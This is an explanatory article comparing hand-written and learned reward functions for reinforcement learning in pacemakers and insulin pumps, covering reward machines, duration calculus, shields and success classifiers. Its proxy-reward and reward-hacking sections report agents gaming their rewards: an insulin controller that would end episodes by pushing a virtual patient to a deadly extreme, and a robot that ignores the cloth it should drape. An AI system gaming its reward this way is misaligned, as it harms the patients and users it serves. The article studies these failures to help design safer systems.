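# Learned versus hand-specified reward functions in safety-critical reinforcement learning

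## What a reward function is, and two medical devices as examples

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by scoring the results of its actions and adjusting it so that later total scores are higher. The rule that produces the score is called the reward function. Nobody shows the controller the right action, so it learns what counts as good or bad behaviour only from the score. A badly chosen reward function wastes computer time in a video game, but in a pacemaker or an insulin pump it can injure someone. Researchers disagree about whether engineers should write the reward function for such a device as explicit rules, an algorithm should fit it to examples that clinicians have labelled, or a team should combine the two.

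### States, actions and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, divides the problem into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. The environment presents a state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The agent's policy maps what it observes to what it does, and training changes the policy. For an insulin pump, the action is a dose, and the environment includes the patient, the glucose sensor and the next meal.

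Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, give the usual formal version, a Markov decision process with five parts (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P is the transition function, which determines the next state from the present state and action. R is the reward function, which gives a number for a state and an action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state and action hold everything that helps predict the next state. The policy should maximise the expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones shrunk by γ at each step:

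return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose a pump's controller has to choose between two doses, and each reward is minus the danger of the next glucose reading. The first dose leads to rewards of −4, −10 and −25, and the second to −6, −6 and −5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first dose has a return of −4 − 9.9 − 24.5 = −38.4 and the second a return of −6 − 5.9 − 4.9 = −16.8, so the controller chooses the second even though its first reward is lower. With γ = 0, only the first reward would count and the controller would choose the first dose. Fox and colleagues used 0.99 with steps of five minutes, so a reward an hour away counts about 89% as much as an immediate one, and a reward a day away about 6%.

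### Why the trial and error happens elsewhere

A setting is safety-critical when a controller's mistake can kill or injure someone. Reinforcement learning is risky in such settings because an agent learns by trying actions whose results it cannot predict. An agent can lose a game thousands of times while learning to play it well, but similar failures could harm patients. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) explains that many healthcare projects learn from past medical records because testing a policy on patients is infeasible or even unethical.

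Records, though, contain only what doctors actually did. Riachi and colleagues describe a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose reward function subtracted points for high organ-failure scores. The policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Critics pointed out that doctors had treated those patients aggressively and that their organ-failure scores were high because they were so ill. The training data paired aggressive treatment with poor rewards and included no examples of what happens to such patients without it.

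The alternative is a simulator, where the agent can explore freely but learns only about the simulated patient. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tabulates clinical studies, and for many of them it lists only retrospective evaluation or only a simulated trial. One exception is a proof-of-concept trial in type 2 diabetes, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 and cited in *Insulin4RL* (2026), a paper on learning insulin treatment from intensive-care records.

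### The dual-chamber pacemaker

A heartbeat begins at the sinoatrial node in the right atrium, one of the heart's two upper chambers. An electrical wave makes the atria contract. The atrioventricular node then delays the wave, which gives the lower chambers, the ventricles, time to fill with blood before they contract. *Show, Don't Tell* (Komp, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports that this delay is typically 150 to 250 milliseconds at 60 beats a minute. In bradycardia, the heart beats too slowly or drops beats because a step in this sequence fails.

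A dual-chamber pacemaker can sense the heart's own beat, or deliver a pulse that triggers one, in both the right atrium and the right ventricle. This gives four kinds of event: atrial sense, atrial pace, ventricular sense and ventricular pace. A trace is a record of these events with their times. The device should pace only when the heart fails to beat by itself. According to Dole, Gupta and colleagues (2023) in *Correct-by-Construction Reinforcement Learning of Cardiac Pacemakers from Duration Calculus Requirements*, natural beats are better for the patient, and the battery lasts longer.

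The device runs several timers at once to decide when a beat is missing. The default values below come from Boston Scientific's *PACEMAKER System Specification* (2007), which the company released for teaching and academic research. The VA interval is instead calculated by subtracting the AV delay from the lower rate interval.

| Timer | Starts at | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rate interval | Ventricular event | 1,000 ms (60 a minute) | Longest wait before a pace |
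| VA interval | Ventricular event | 850 ms | If it ends with no atrial beat, the device paces the atrium |
| AV delay | Atrial event | 150 ms | If it ends with no ventricular beat, the device paces the ventricle |
| Upper rate interval | Ventricular event | 500 ms (120 a minute) | No ventricular pace before it ends |
| Ventricular blanking | Atrial pace | 40 ms | The device does not respond to ventricular signals at all |
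| Ventricular refractory period | Ventricular event | 320 ms | Ventricular senses neither cancel nor trigger a pace |
| Atrial refractory period | Ventricular event | 250 ms | Atrial senses neither cancel nor trigger a pace |

Blanking and refractory periods both guard against false signals. Just after a pulse, the sensing amplifier may be saturated, and a pulse in the atrium can look like a beat in the ventricle, so the device blanks the channel and ignores any signal that arrives. During a refractory period, the device registers a signal and may restart the refractory timer, but it does not change the main timing.

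A cycle starts at 0 ms, when the ventricle beats and the refractory, upper rate and VA timers start. The device counts atrial beats again from 250 ms and ventricular beats from 320 ms. If the atrium has not beaten when the VA interval ends at 850 ms, the device paces it, starts the AV delay, and blanks the ventricular channel until 890 ms. If the wave gets through and the ventricle beats at, say, 970 ms, the device cancels its ventricular pulse and a new cycle starts from that beat. If the ventricle has not beaten by 1,000 ms, the device paces it, one second after the previous ventricular beat.

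The upper rate limit takes effect when an atrial beat comes early. If the atrium beats at 300 ms, the AV delay ends at 450 ms, but the device may not pace the ventricle before 500 ms, so it delays the pulse by 50 ms.

Some pacemakers count from the atrium instead of the ventricle. Komp and colleagues measure the lower rate interval from one atrial event to the next, and Bodziock, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid atrial pacing above the maximum sensor rate*, note that modern dual-chamber devices typically do the same in their ordinary mode. Even a simple requirement like "pace at 60 a minute" can therefore be read in two ways. For example, suppose the lower rate is 60 a minute, the AV delay is 250 ms, and the patient's own conduction takes 120 ms. A device that counts from the ventricle will pace the atrium every 870 ms, while one that counts from the atrium will pace it every 1,000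 ms.

### Why the current signal is not enough

When both chambers are silent, a ventricular pulse would break the upper rate limit if the last ventricular beat was 400 ms ago. If the last beat was 1,000 ms ago and the atrium has already had its pulse, omitting the ventricular pulse would break the lower rate limit. The current signal is the same in both cases, so a reward function that uses only that signal would give the pulse the same score in both and be wrong in one of them.

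*Tachycardia with a shock* (Nirthanakumaran, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes a 43-year-old woman who fainted twice after receiving a dual-chamber defibrillator, a device that also paces. A premature ventricular beat had fallen inside the blanking period after an atrial pulse, so the device did not register it and delivered the next ventricular pulse on schedule. The device recorded a gap of 1,200 ms between that pulse and the previous ventricular beat, but the true gap was 355 ms. The heart muscle was still recovering, and the pulse set off a rhythm that degenerated into ventricular fibrillation, which the device ended with a shock. The right score for a pulse depends on the beats before it. A reward function computed from the device's own timing would have marked this pulse as correct because the device had missed the premature beat.

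Designers can supply the missing history in two ways. They can add it to the state, as Dole and colleagues did by including the last 10 AV intervals in their agent's observations. Or they can give the reward function its own memory, for example by using a reward machine. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes this as a finite automaton that can give the same transition different rewards depending on what happened before it.

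### The insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that controls blood glucose, so they have to dose themselves. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages health over years, while too much drives it low, which can quickly cause coma or death. An artificial pancreas connects a continuous glucose monitor, which gives a reading every five minutes, to a pump and a control algorithm. Commercial systems still relied on users to announce meals when Fox and colleagues wrote their paper. They wanted to remove this step, so their controller had to infer each meal from sensor readings.

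Timing also complicates pump rewards, because insulin takes time to act and doses given close together can build up. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes a diabetes testbed, computes reward from predicted glucose trajectories because the immediate reading does not yet reflect these delayed effects. It also penalises low glucose more heavily than high, because low glucose is the more acute danger. Fox and colleagues accounted for the past by giving the policy the previous four hours of data at every step, consisting of 48 glucose readings and 48 insulin doses.

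Fox and colleagues used 30 virtual patients from an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator, which models how glucose enters the blood from the gut and liver and how insulin removes it. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the original simulator, with 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children, as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The same review cites a report by the simulator's developers that six control algorithms have since advanced to clinical practice. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, from January 2026, still relies on this kind of software, with sensor drift and pump delay built in. Simulation is attractive because it is fast. The experiments of Fox and colleagues covered more than 2.1 million simulated hours, or about 240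 years.

The pump thus has a far better simulator of the patient than most medical problems do, but the simulator is still an approximation. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions left out the daily rhythm of insulin sensitivity, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. A 2017 version added this rhythm. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, warned that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people, and that simulation is mainly useful for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs.

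### Proxy and true reward

People want a pump to keep the patient well for decades at bearable expense and trouble. That is the true reward, and no sensor measures it. The policy instead trains on a proxy reward. Fox and colleagues used the negative of a published risk score for the current glucose level. The score rates 70 mg/dL, a mildly low value, as at least as risky as 280.

Each score is medically sensible on its own, but their sum favours short episodes. Every reward is negative, and the simulation stops when glucose reaches an unsafe extreme, so a policy that maximised this proxy would push the virtual patient to the extreme as fast as it could. To prevent this, Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. A patient who stayed at a risk of 25 forever would lose only 25 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2,500 in discounted reward, so ending the episode early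 now gives a lower total.

This is reward misspecification: the policy that does best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than another policy would. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a broader definition, which requires only that the proxy fail to rank outcomes in the same order as the true reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts the errors by origin. A proxy can give the right concerns the wrong weights, measure something other than the intended quantity, or measure the right quantity over too narrow a range of times or places. A pump reward that counted only daytime readings would have the last fault.

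Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits such errors, scoring highly on the proxy but poorly on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They proved that, across all policies, including those that choose partly at random, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, giving everything the same score. The result holds for both formulas and neural networks, so neither specifying a reward by hand nor learning it can guarantee a useful proxy that is safe under every possible policy.

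*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a less strict test from work by Laidlaw and colleagues. The test applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy counts as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy is the controller already in use, the proxy is hackable when optimising it leaves patients worse off than before.

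There are three positions on where the proxy should come from. Dole and colleagues argue for writing it by hand. They think engineers should state a device's requirements in formal logic and compile them into automata that can score and constrain the controller, so that people can inspect the rules. Komp and colleagues argue for learning it, because translating requirements into logic is difficult and error-prone, while specialists find it much easier to label traces as good or bad. A reward classifier trained on those labels can then supply the score. The third position, one version of which appears in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback*, combines the two by keeping a written reward or written safety limits as the base and using human feedback or other data to correct and complete it.

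## The case for writing the reward by hand

A pacemaker has no sensor that measures reward, so someone has to program the reward function. *Reward Machines* points out that learning algorithms usually treat this function as a black box, even though they could be given access to its code. Supporters of hand-written rewards want people to see the code too. A cardiologist can read a rule and object to it before anyone trains a controller on it. Engineers can check whether two rules contradict each other and trace each rule to the requirement it came from.

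In *From Text to Life*, a doctoral dissertation on pacemaker design, Komp (2024) uses the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine as a warning. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave several patients overdoses. If an experienced operator edited the dose and returned the cursor to its home position while slower background tasks were still setting up the beam, the software failed to register the change. Standard tests had found no fault. According to Komp, one of the main causes was that nobody had specified the timing between concurrent functions. A pacemaker consists largely of such timing relationships. Komp also co-wrote Dole and colleagues' pacemaker work and led the later work on learned rewards, so he has argued for both approaches.

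### A reward machine for a simple pacing rule

A reward machine turns a timing rule into scores. The simplest version in *Reward Machines* has five parts, (U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ), and reads events from a set P:

- U is a finite set of states, and the machine starts in u₀.
- F is a set of terminal states, where the machine stops.
- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F gives the next state, from the present state and the events that have just occurred. (2^P is the set of all subsets of P, since several events can occur together.)
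- δᵣ : U × 2^P → ℝ gives the reward, from the same two inputs.

A separate labelling function translates what happens in the environment into events, for example by turning a voltage signal into "ventricular beat". In the general version, δᵣ returns a reward function for the current step instead of a single number.

One example is a pacemaker that serves only the ventricle and measures time in ticks of 250 ms. Its only rule is to pace if the ventricle has been silent for 1,000 ms, and never earlier. Each tick has at most one event, either a natural beat or a pace. States u₀ to u₃ record how many silent ticks have passed since the last beat or pace, and f is a terminal state for mistakes. Each cell gives the next state and the reward.

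| State | Silent ticks so far | No event | Natural beat | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | 0 | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 | f, −1 |
| u₁ | 1 | u₂, 0 | u₀, 0 | f, −1 |
| u₂ | 2 | u₃, 0 | u₀, 0 | f, −1 |
| u₃ | 3 | f, −1 | u₀, 0 | u₀, +1 |

Suppose the ventricle beats at 0 ms and then stops beating, and the controller paces at 1,000 ms. The machine passes through u₁, u₂ and u₃ with rewards of 0, and the pace returns it to u₀ and earns a reward of 1. If the controller paces again 500 ms later, the same action earns −1 because the machine is in u₁, and the run ends.

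A cardiologist who reads the first row will find an error. The row restarts the count when a signal arrives 250 ms after the last event, but Boston Scientific's default refractory period is 320 ms, so this signal should not affect the main timing. Changing that cell to "u₁, 0" fixes most of the problem. A complete fix needs a few more states, because the early signal also restarts the refractory period, so a second signal at 500 ms would also be refractory.

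Because the score depends on the past, the controller needs the machine's state as well as the heart's. With both, the standard theory of Markov decision processes applies again. Access to the machine can also reduce the amount of training data needed. After a single pace, the learning algorithm can look up the reward that pace would have earned in each of the machine's four states and learn from all four.

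*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks need this kind of memory, because no reward based only on the current step can express them. One of its examples has two states with two actions each. The designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states, and wants the three accepted policies to score equally well. No reward based only on the current step can do this, because if switching to the second action in either state alone doesn't lower the score, switching in both doesn't lower it either, and the unacceptable policy scores as well as the others. A reward with memory could penalise the second action in one state only when the agent has already taken it in the other.

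Reward machines have finitely many states, so they cannot keep a count that grows without bound, such as the number of paces since a pacemaker was implanted. They can count the ticks between beats, because pacemaker timers all have maximum lengths.

### From plain English to duration calculus

A dual-chamber pacemaker runs many overlapping timers, and a single table for all of them would be enormous. Dole, Komp and their co-authors therefore write the rules in a formal logic and use a program to build the automata.

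The starting point is Boston Scientific's 2007 pacemaker specification, which is written in ordinary English and was released without the company's proprietary algorithms. Komp restates the dual-chamber part as 33 numbered sentences. Under sentence 33, for example, a scheduled ventricular pace must wait until the upper rate limit permits it.

The next step is to translate these sentences into duration calculus, a logic for statements about stretches of time. Ordinary temporal logics deal well with the order of events but poorly with how long things last. A formula in duration calculus is true or false of an interval within a trace, and these are its main elements:

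| Formula | Meaning for an interval |
|---|---|
| ⌈P⌉ | P holds at every moment inside the interval |
| ⌈P⌉• | The interval is a single moment, and P holds then |
| D₁ ⌢ D₂ | The interval splits into two parts, with D₁ true of the first and D₂ of the second |
| ℓ ≥ c | The interval lasts at least c |
| ∫P ≤ c | P holds for a total of at most c |
| ΣP ≤ c | P occurs at most c times |
| □D | D is true of every interval inside this one |

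Dole, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Event-Triggered and Time-Triggered Duration Calculus for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give a rule for heart rate as an example, with time in seconds and hb for a heartbeat:

□[(ℓ = 60) → (60 ≤ Σhb ≤ 100)]

A safety rule that requires between 60 and 100 heartbeats in every stretch of 60 seconds has a flaw that a reader can find with pencil and paper. A heart that stops for 20 seconds, beats 80 times in the next 40, and repeats this pattern has exactly 80 beats in every minute, so it satisfies the rule even though the patient faints. Adding a limit on the time between successive beats fixes the flaw.

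### One requirement in full

Komp works through an upper rate limit of 130 beats a minute for a pacemaker that serves only the ventricle. In English, the device must not deliver ventricular paces faster than this. A minute has 60,000 ms, and 60,000 ÷ 130 = 461.5, which rounds up to 462 ms between paces. With p for a ventricular pace, one way to write the rule is:

□[(⌈p⌉• ⌢ ⌈¬p⌉ ⌢ ⌈p⌉•) → ℓ ≥ 462]

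The part before the arrow matches intervals that start and end with a pace, with none in between. The part after it requires each such interval to last at least 462 ms.

Komp's translation program uses a restricted form of the logic, in which each measurement starts from a named event, here the latest pace. It builds the automaton in three passes. The first pass replaces the time condition with a marker, E, which stands for "at least 462 ms have passed since the latest pace". The remaining formula concerns only the order of events, so the second pass can compile it into an ordinary finite automaton. The third pass restores the timing by adding a clock, x, that restarts at every pace, and putting the condition x ≥ 462 on each transition marked E.

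In simplified form, the automaton waits for a first pace, starts the clock, and checks it at every later pace. If the device paces at 0, 500 and 900 ms, the clock reads 500 ms at the second pace, which is acceptable, so it restarts. At the third pace the clock reads 400 ms, so the automaton moves to a failure state.

The finished formula is short enough to compare with the original requirement, and the two differ. The formula measures only from one pace to the next, so it allows a pace 200 ms after a natural beat. Boston Scientific's upper rate interval starts at any ventricular event, and Komp's dual-chamber rules also include natural beats.

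Komp's tables list the numbered English requirements that each formula implements. These links have to be recorded carefully. Requirements 26 and 27 cover ventricular safety pacing, which prevents the device from wrongly cancelling a needed pace, and the table links the safety pacing formula to 26. The chapter's section on testing instead cites requirements 29 to 31 for it, which cover premature beats and electrical noise. An outsider can spot this mistake because the requirements, the formulas and the links between them are all written down.

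### Stopwatch automata and bounded heartbeats

An automaton with clocks can measure the time since an event, but a condition such as ∫P ≤ c limits the total time P holds, which may be spread over several intervals. A stopwatch automaton can check this because its clocks can pause. The stopwatch runs only while P holds, and the automaton accepts the trace only if the final reading is at most c.

Dole and colleagues build the automaton for a long formula from automata for its parts. For D₁ ⌢ D₂, their program tries every point where the first part could end and the second begin, joins the two automata there, and accepts a trace if any joined version does. For "and", it runs the two automata side by side, and for "not", it swaps acceptance and rejection.

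This method faces a theoretical obstacle because no algorithm can decide, for every formula of unrestricted duration calculus, whether some trace satisfies it. The logic can describe the running of a simple computer with two counters, so such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every stopwatch automaton whether it accepts at least one trace.

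The regularity of the heart makes it possible to avoid this problem. Every atrial event restarts the pacemaker's timing obligations, and every timer has a maximum length. Dole and colleagues therefore concluded that they needed to consider only traces with a fixed maximum number of events. For such traces the automaton has no loops, so it has finitely many paths. Each path is a list of linear conditions on the waiting times between events, such as t₁ ≤ 150 and t₁ + t₂ ≥ 500, and a standard solver can determine whether any waiting times satisfy them all. The problem is NP-complete, so a large set of rules may take a very long time to check, but the check always finishes.

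### The safety game and the shield

A pacemaker may be unable to follow a set of rules even if some trace satisfies them. Suppose an engineer requires a ventricular event at least every 1,000 ms and also prohibits pacing within 1,200 ms of the last event. A heart that beats on its own every 800 ms satisfies both rules, so a search for a satisfying trace succeeds. If the heart stops beating on its own, the pacemaker has to break one of the rules.

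Dole and colleagues therefore treat the rules as a game between the pacemaker, which controls the paces, and the heart, which controls the natural beats. The algorithm begins with all situations that break no rule. It deletes any situation in which, whatever the pacemaker does, the heart's behaviour could lead to a broken rule or a deleted situation, and it repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining situations form the safe region. With the two contradictory rules, the algorithm deletes the silent heart at 1,000 ms, then the situations that lead to it, and eventually the starting point, so the engineer learns that no pacemaker can satisfy both.

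In each situation, the shield permits every action that is certain to keep the device inside the safe region and blocks the rest. Because the algorithm works backwards from violations, the shield also blocks actions that break no rule now but would make a later violation unavoidable.

A strict rule leaves the controller little to learn. With ticks of 250 ms, a shield enforcing the simple pacing rule would allow the controller only to wait during the first three ticks and, if the ventricle was still silent, only to pace on the fourth. Komp concedes that training a controller to copy an automaton has limited use when engineers could install the automaton directly. Learning becomes worthwhile once a looser requirement leaves several safe actions and the controller can use a reward to choose among them.

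The full dual-chamber rules were too large to combine into one automaton, so Dole and colleagues compiled each requirement separately and ran the automata in dependency order. They tested the result on two difficult situations, ventricular safety pacing and a pace delayed by the upper rate limit. In the dissertation's version of the second test, Komp found that a premature ventricular beat did not restart the ventricular refractory period as it should have. He judged that this error would not affect his later experiment. The automata handled the rest of both situations correctly, but two hand-designed traces cover only a small sample of possible heart behavior.

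### Compiled rules as the reward

The same compiled rules can serve as a reward machine, which scores actions, or as a shield, which blocks them. Komp and colleagues describe the earlier automata as reward machines, which is accurate for the 2021 paper, where the automaton supplied the reward for a single-chamber pacemaker. But in the 2023 paper, on the dual-chamber device, the automata formed the shield and a separate program supplied the reward. The dissertation reports both arrangements in separate chapters, and the dual-chamber rules do not supply the reward there either.

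A 2021 scheme gave the learner a reward of 1 whenever the automaton was in an accepting state, and 0 otherwise. If a run reaches the accepting states and stays there, its average reward approaches 1 over time, and if it never reaches them, the average is 0. The expected average reward is therefore the probability of satisfying the specification, so a controller that maximises one also maximises the other. In practice the learner maximised discounted reward, which leads to the same policy when the discount factor is close enough to 1.

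The controller could pace or wait, and its only information from the heart was whether the ventricle had just beaten. Nobody told it the length of the pacing interval or the refractory period, so it had to infer both from the rewards. Dole and colleagues tried five versions with increasingly fine time steps:

| Refractory period (ticks) | Pacing interval (ticks) | States of heart and rules combined | Training episodes | Probability that the learned controller satisfies the rules |
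|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 120 | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 270 | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10 | 884 | 250,000 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 14 | 2,882 | 5,000,000 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 16 | 4,360 | 10,000,000 | 0.00 |

A model checker, which calculates the best achievable probability directly, gave 1.00 for all five cases. A correct controller existed in the last case too, but the learning algorithm, tabular Q-learning, failed to find it. Tabular Q-learning stores a separate estimate for every state and action, and it scales badly. At 60 beats a minute, dividing the interval into 16 ticks makes each tick 62.5 ms, which is still too coarse to represent a 40 ms blanking period. So a correct reward did not guarantee a working controller, even for a much simplified device.

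According to the paper, the method does not produce controllers that are correct by construction. Engineers must still test whatever the learner produces. When they do not know the environment's probabilities, they also cannot say in advance how many episodes the learner will need.

Komp also describes a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal on slippery ice without sliding into traps. The written rules let the agent wait as often as it liked, so when it landed next to two traps, it waited forever. Once Komp saw this, he added a one-line rule against waiting twice in a row, and the behaviour stopped.

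### Compiled rules as a shield

The 2023 experiment concerned a patient whose atrioventricular node blocks every third beat, a pattern called 3:2 heart block. A standard pacemaker supplies the missing ventricular beat, but only after its timer runs out. If the heart is beating quickly, the paced beat comes noticeably late, and patients can feel the irregularity. Dole and colleagues wanted a controller that would time the missing beat to match the heart's own rhythm.

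They relaxed one requirement. The standard rules fix the ventricular pace at the end of the AV interval, the wait after an atrial beat. The relaxed rules allowed it at any time within that interval, while the shield still enforced the other requirements. The hand-written reward was higher the more closely the pacing matched the natural rhythm. It also enforced a delay of two time steps after the expected beat, so that the controller would not learn to pace a heart that was about to beat on its own. The simulated heart had the 3:2 block and could randomly speed up or slow down, with a 10% chance of each.

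Over a run of 5,000 time steps, the standard pacemaker delivered every ventricular pace 15 steps into the interval, whatever the heart's own rate. The learned controller settled on pacing two steps after the missed beat. In one stretch, the atrium beat at step 834 and the ventricle followed seven steps later, at 841. The atrium beat again at 859 and the ventricle followed at 866. The atrium then beat at 884, but the ventricle did not follow at 891, so the controller paced it at 893.

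One exception occurred when the natural beat came six steps after the atrial beat. The reward favoured pacing at step eight, but this would have broken the upper rate limit, so the controller paced at step nine.

The controller repeatedly tried to pace immediately after an atrial beat, during the blanking period, when the requirements do not permit a pace, and the shield blocked each attempt. The controller had therefore not learned from the reward to avoid a basic error, and safety depended on the shield. Dole and colleagues propose keeping the shield in place after the controller stops learning. The experiment covers a single disorder in a simple heart model and measured timing, so it is still an assumption that patients would feel better.

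Komp's dissertation describes a similar experiment with a different reward. The controller earns 5 points for pacing one step after the expected natural beat, one point less for each further step of delay, and nothing if it is more than four steps late. The target delay is one step in the dissertation and two in the paper. A reader can see the discrepancy and ask a cardiologist which delay is better.

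Komp's account of the shield is also simpler than the general theory. During the AV interval, the shield permits a pace if it would respect the upper and lower rate limits, and at all other times it permits only waiting. An engineer could write that rule by hand without solving a game. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using a hand-written shield than for the full method of translating logic into automata and computing a safe region from them.

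### The cost of translation

The main objection to writing the reward by hand is the work involved. *From Text to Life* describes writing requirements in formal logic as often labour-intensive and error-prone. Few of the people who translate requirements are fluent in formal languages. Komp and his co-authors translated both sets of pacemaker requirements by hand, and they often had to split one English requirement into several formulas.

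The history of the Boston Scientific document supports the objection. According to Komp, an early translation into the specification language Z omitted the blanking and refractory periods, without which a pacemaker is unsafe. Another translation appeared complete, but its author did not verify that it worked. A research seminar on the pacemaker challenge concluded that formal methods and their tools were not yet mature enough for commercial device development. The document describes a generic device based on an older model, and specifications for modern devices run to hundreds of pages.

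One reply is to automate the translation. Komp describes a tool called Janaka, which prompts a language model with an English description and some example traces to generate candidate formulas. Janaka scores each candidate by how well the traces satisfy it. If none scores high enough, it blanks out random parts of the best ones and searches for replacements that fit better.

In a test on cataract surgery, Janaka improved the language model's formula by replacing "always" with "next" at the start. The result was still wrong, because the surgeon uses forceps throughout the operation to hold the eye steady and the formula treated their use as a single event. Janaka can swap elements of a formula, but it cannot add one that the language model left out. The dissertation dates from 2024, and language models have improved greatly since, so the test is weak evidence of how well a current model would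 translate. An engineer would still need a way to check whether the translation was right.

A second reply accepts that a first specification will be imperfect and improves it during training. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present a system called AutoSpec for tasks such as "reach region A while avoiding region B, then reach region C". It represents the task as a graph whose edges are the separate stages. When the controller fails too often at one stage, AutoSpec collects sample runs and tries four repairs in order:

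1. It shrinks the target to the part that successful runs have reached, and enlarges the forbidden region around places where runs have failed.
2. It adds a waypoint halfway along successful runs, so that one hard stage becomes two easier ones.
3. It restricts the starting region to points from which runs have succeeded.
4. It looks for a detour through another region already in the graph.

In one test, the goal region included a blocked room from which the agent could not escape. AutoSpec's first repair removed that room from the goal, and the success rate rose from 15% to 85%. In randomly generated mazes of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60%, and average training time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec works only if the underlying learner finds at least a few successful runs. With another learning algorithm, which spread its exploration over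 all stages at once, some stages had no successes, so AutoSpec could not repair them.

Ambadkar and colleagues proved that every run that satisfies a specification refined by AutoSpec also satisfies the original. This guarantee is valuable for a medical device because automatic refinement cannot remove a safety rule, but it also means that AutoSpec cannot relax a rule that is too strict. More importantly, AutoSpec requires a specification already written in logic, and its experiments involve mazes and a simulated robot arm. It helps when a correct specification gives the learner too little guidance, whereas the objection about pacemakers concerns incorrect specifications.

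If an engineer writes the 462 ms rule for paces alone and forgets natural beats, a pace 200 ms after a natural beat satisfies the written rule. AutoSpec would count that run as a success and leave the rule unchanged. Someone who knows how pacemakers work would have to read the formula and notice the omission.

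## The case for learning the reward from examples

A cardiologist who sees a pace 200 ms after a natural beat can reject the trace even if nobody has written a rule against it. Supporters of learned rewards rely on this ability to judge an outcome without a written definition. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) argue in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that people often find it easier to say whether an outcome is a success than to write a program that decides. Komp and colleagues make the same argument about pacemaker traces.

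The argument is strongest for goals that people judge by eye. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, give a written reward for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cylinder to a target:

reward = −0.2 × (distance from arm to cylinder) − (distance from cylinder to target)

The formula is short, but it needs the cylinder's position. A simulator has that position, while a real robot with a camera has only pixels. Engineers can build a vision system to find the cylinder or add sensors, such as accelerometers on a door, but each new task needs its own vision system or sensors.

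Singh and colleagues also tried to write a reward for draping a cloth over a box, scoring the distance between the robot's gripper and its intended final position. The robot moved the gripper straight to that position and left the box undraped. A better formula would have to describe the cloth's folds, which a person can check at a glance.

A pacemaker's inputs are already timed events, which engineers can describe with formulas. The case for learning its reward from examples therefore depends on how hard it is to get every rule right. Robotics researchers also write the reward by hand when that is easy. In *SERL*, a software package for training real robots, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) did so for inserting a component into a circuit board, because the gripper's position showed whether the component was in place.

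### From labels to a reward

For tasks that need a camera, *SERL* offers a success classifier, which becomes a reward in four steps:

1. People collect examples of success and failure, such as photographs of a mug on and off a coaster.
2. An algorithm fits a classifier, usually a neural network, that takes a state s and outputs p(e|s), the probability that the event e (success) has occurred.
3. The reward for each state is r(s) = log p(e|s), using the natural logarithm.
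4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the total.

The fitting in step 2 minimises a loss called cross-entropy. An example with predicted probability p adds −log p to the loss if it is a success and −log(1 − p) if it is a failure. A prediction of 0.9 therefore adds 0.11 for a success and 2.30 for a failure.

Suppose a trained classifier gives these values:

| What the camera shows | Probability of success | Reward |
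|---|---|---|
| Mug far from the coaster | 0.01 | −4.605 |
| Mug touching the coaster's edge | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| Mug on the coaster | 0.90 | −0.105 |

In a run of five steps, a robot starts with the mug far away, pushes it to the edge, and then keeps it on the coaster for three steps. Without discounting, its total reward is −4.605 − 1.609 − 3 × 0.105 = −6.53. A robot that leaves the mug at the edge for the last four steps gets −11.04, so training favours the first robot's behaviour.

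The logarithm gives the policy some guidance before it succeeds. Reaching the edge raises the reward by about 3, whereas a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else would give no credit for it. Neural networks often jump abruptly between low and high probabilities, which removes this benefit. Singh and colleagues smoothed theirs by also training it on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. An even blend of a success and a failure had the label 0.5. Blending helped greatly on two of their three simulated tasks and slightly hurt performance on the third.

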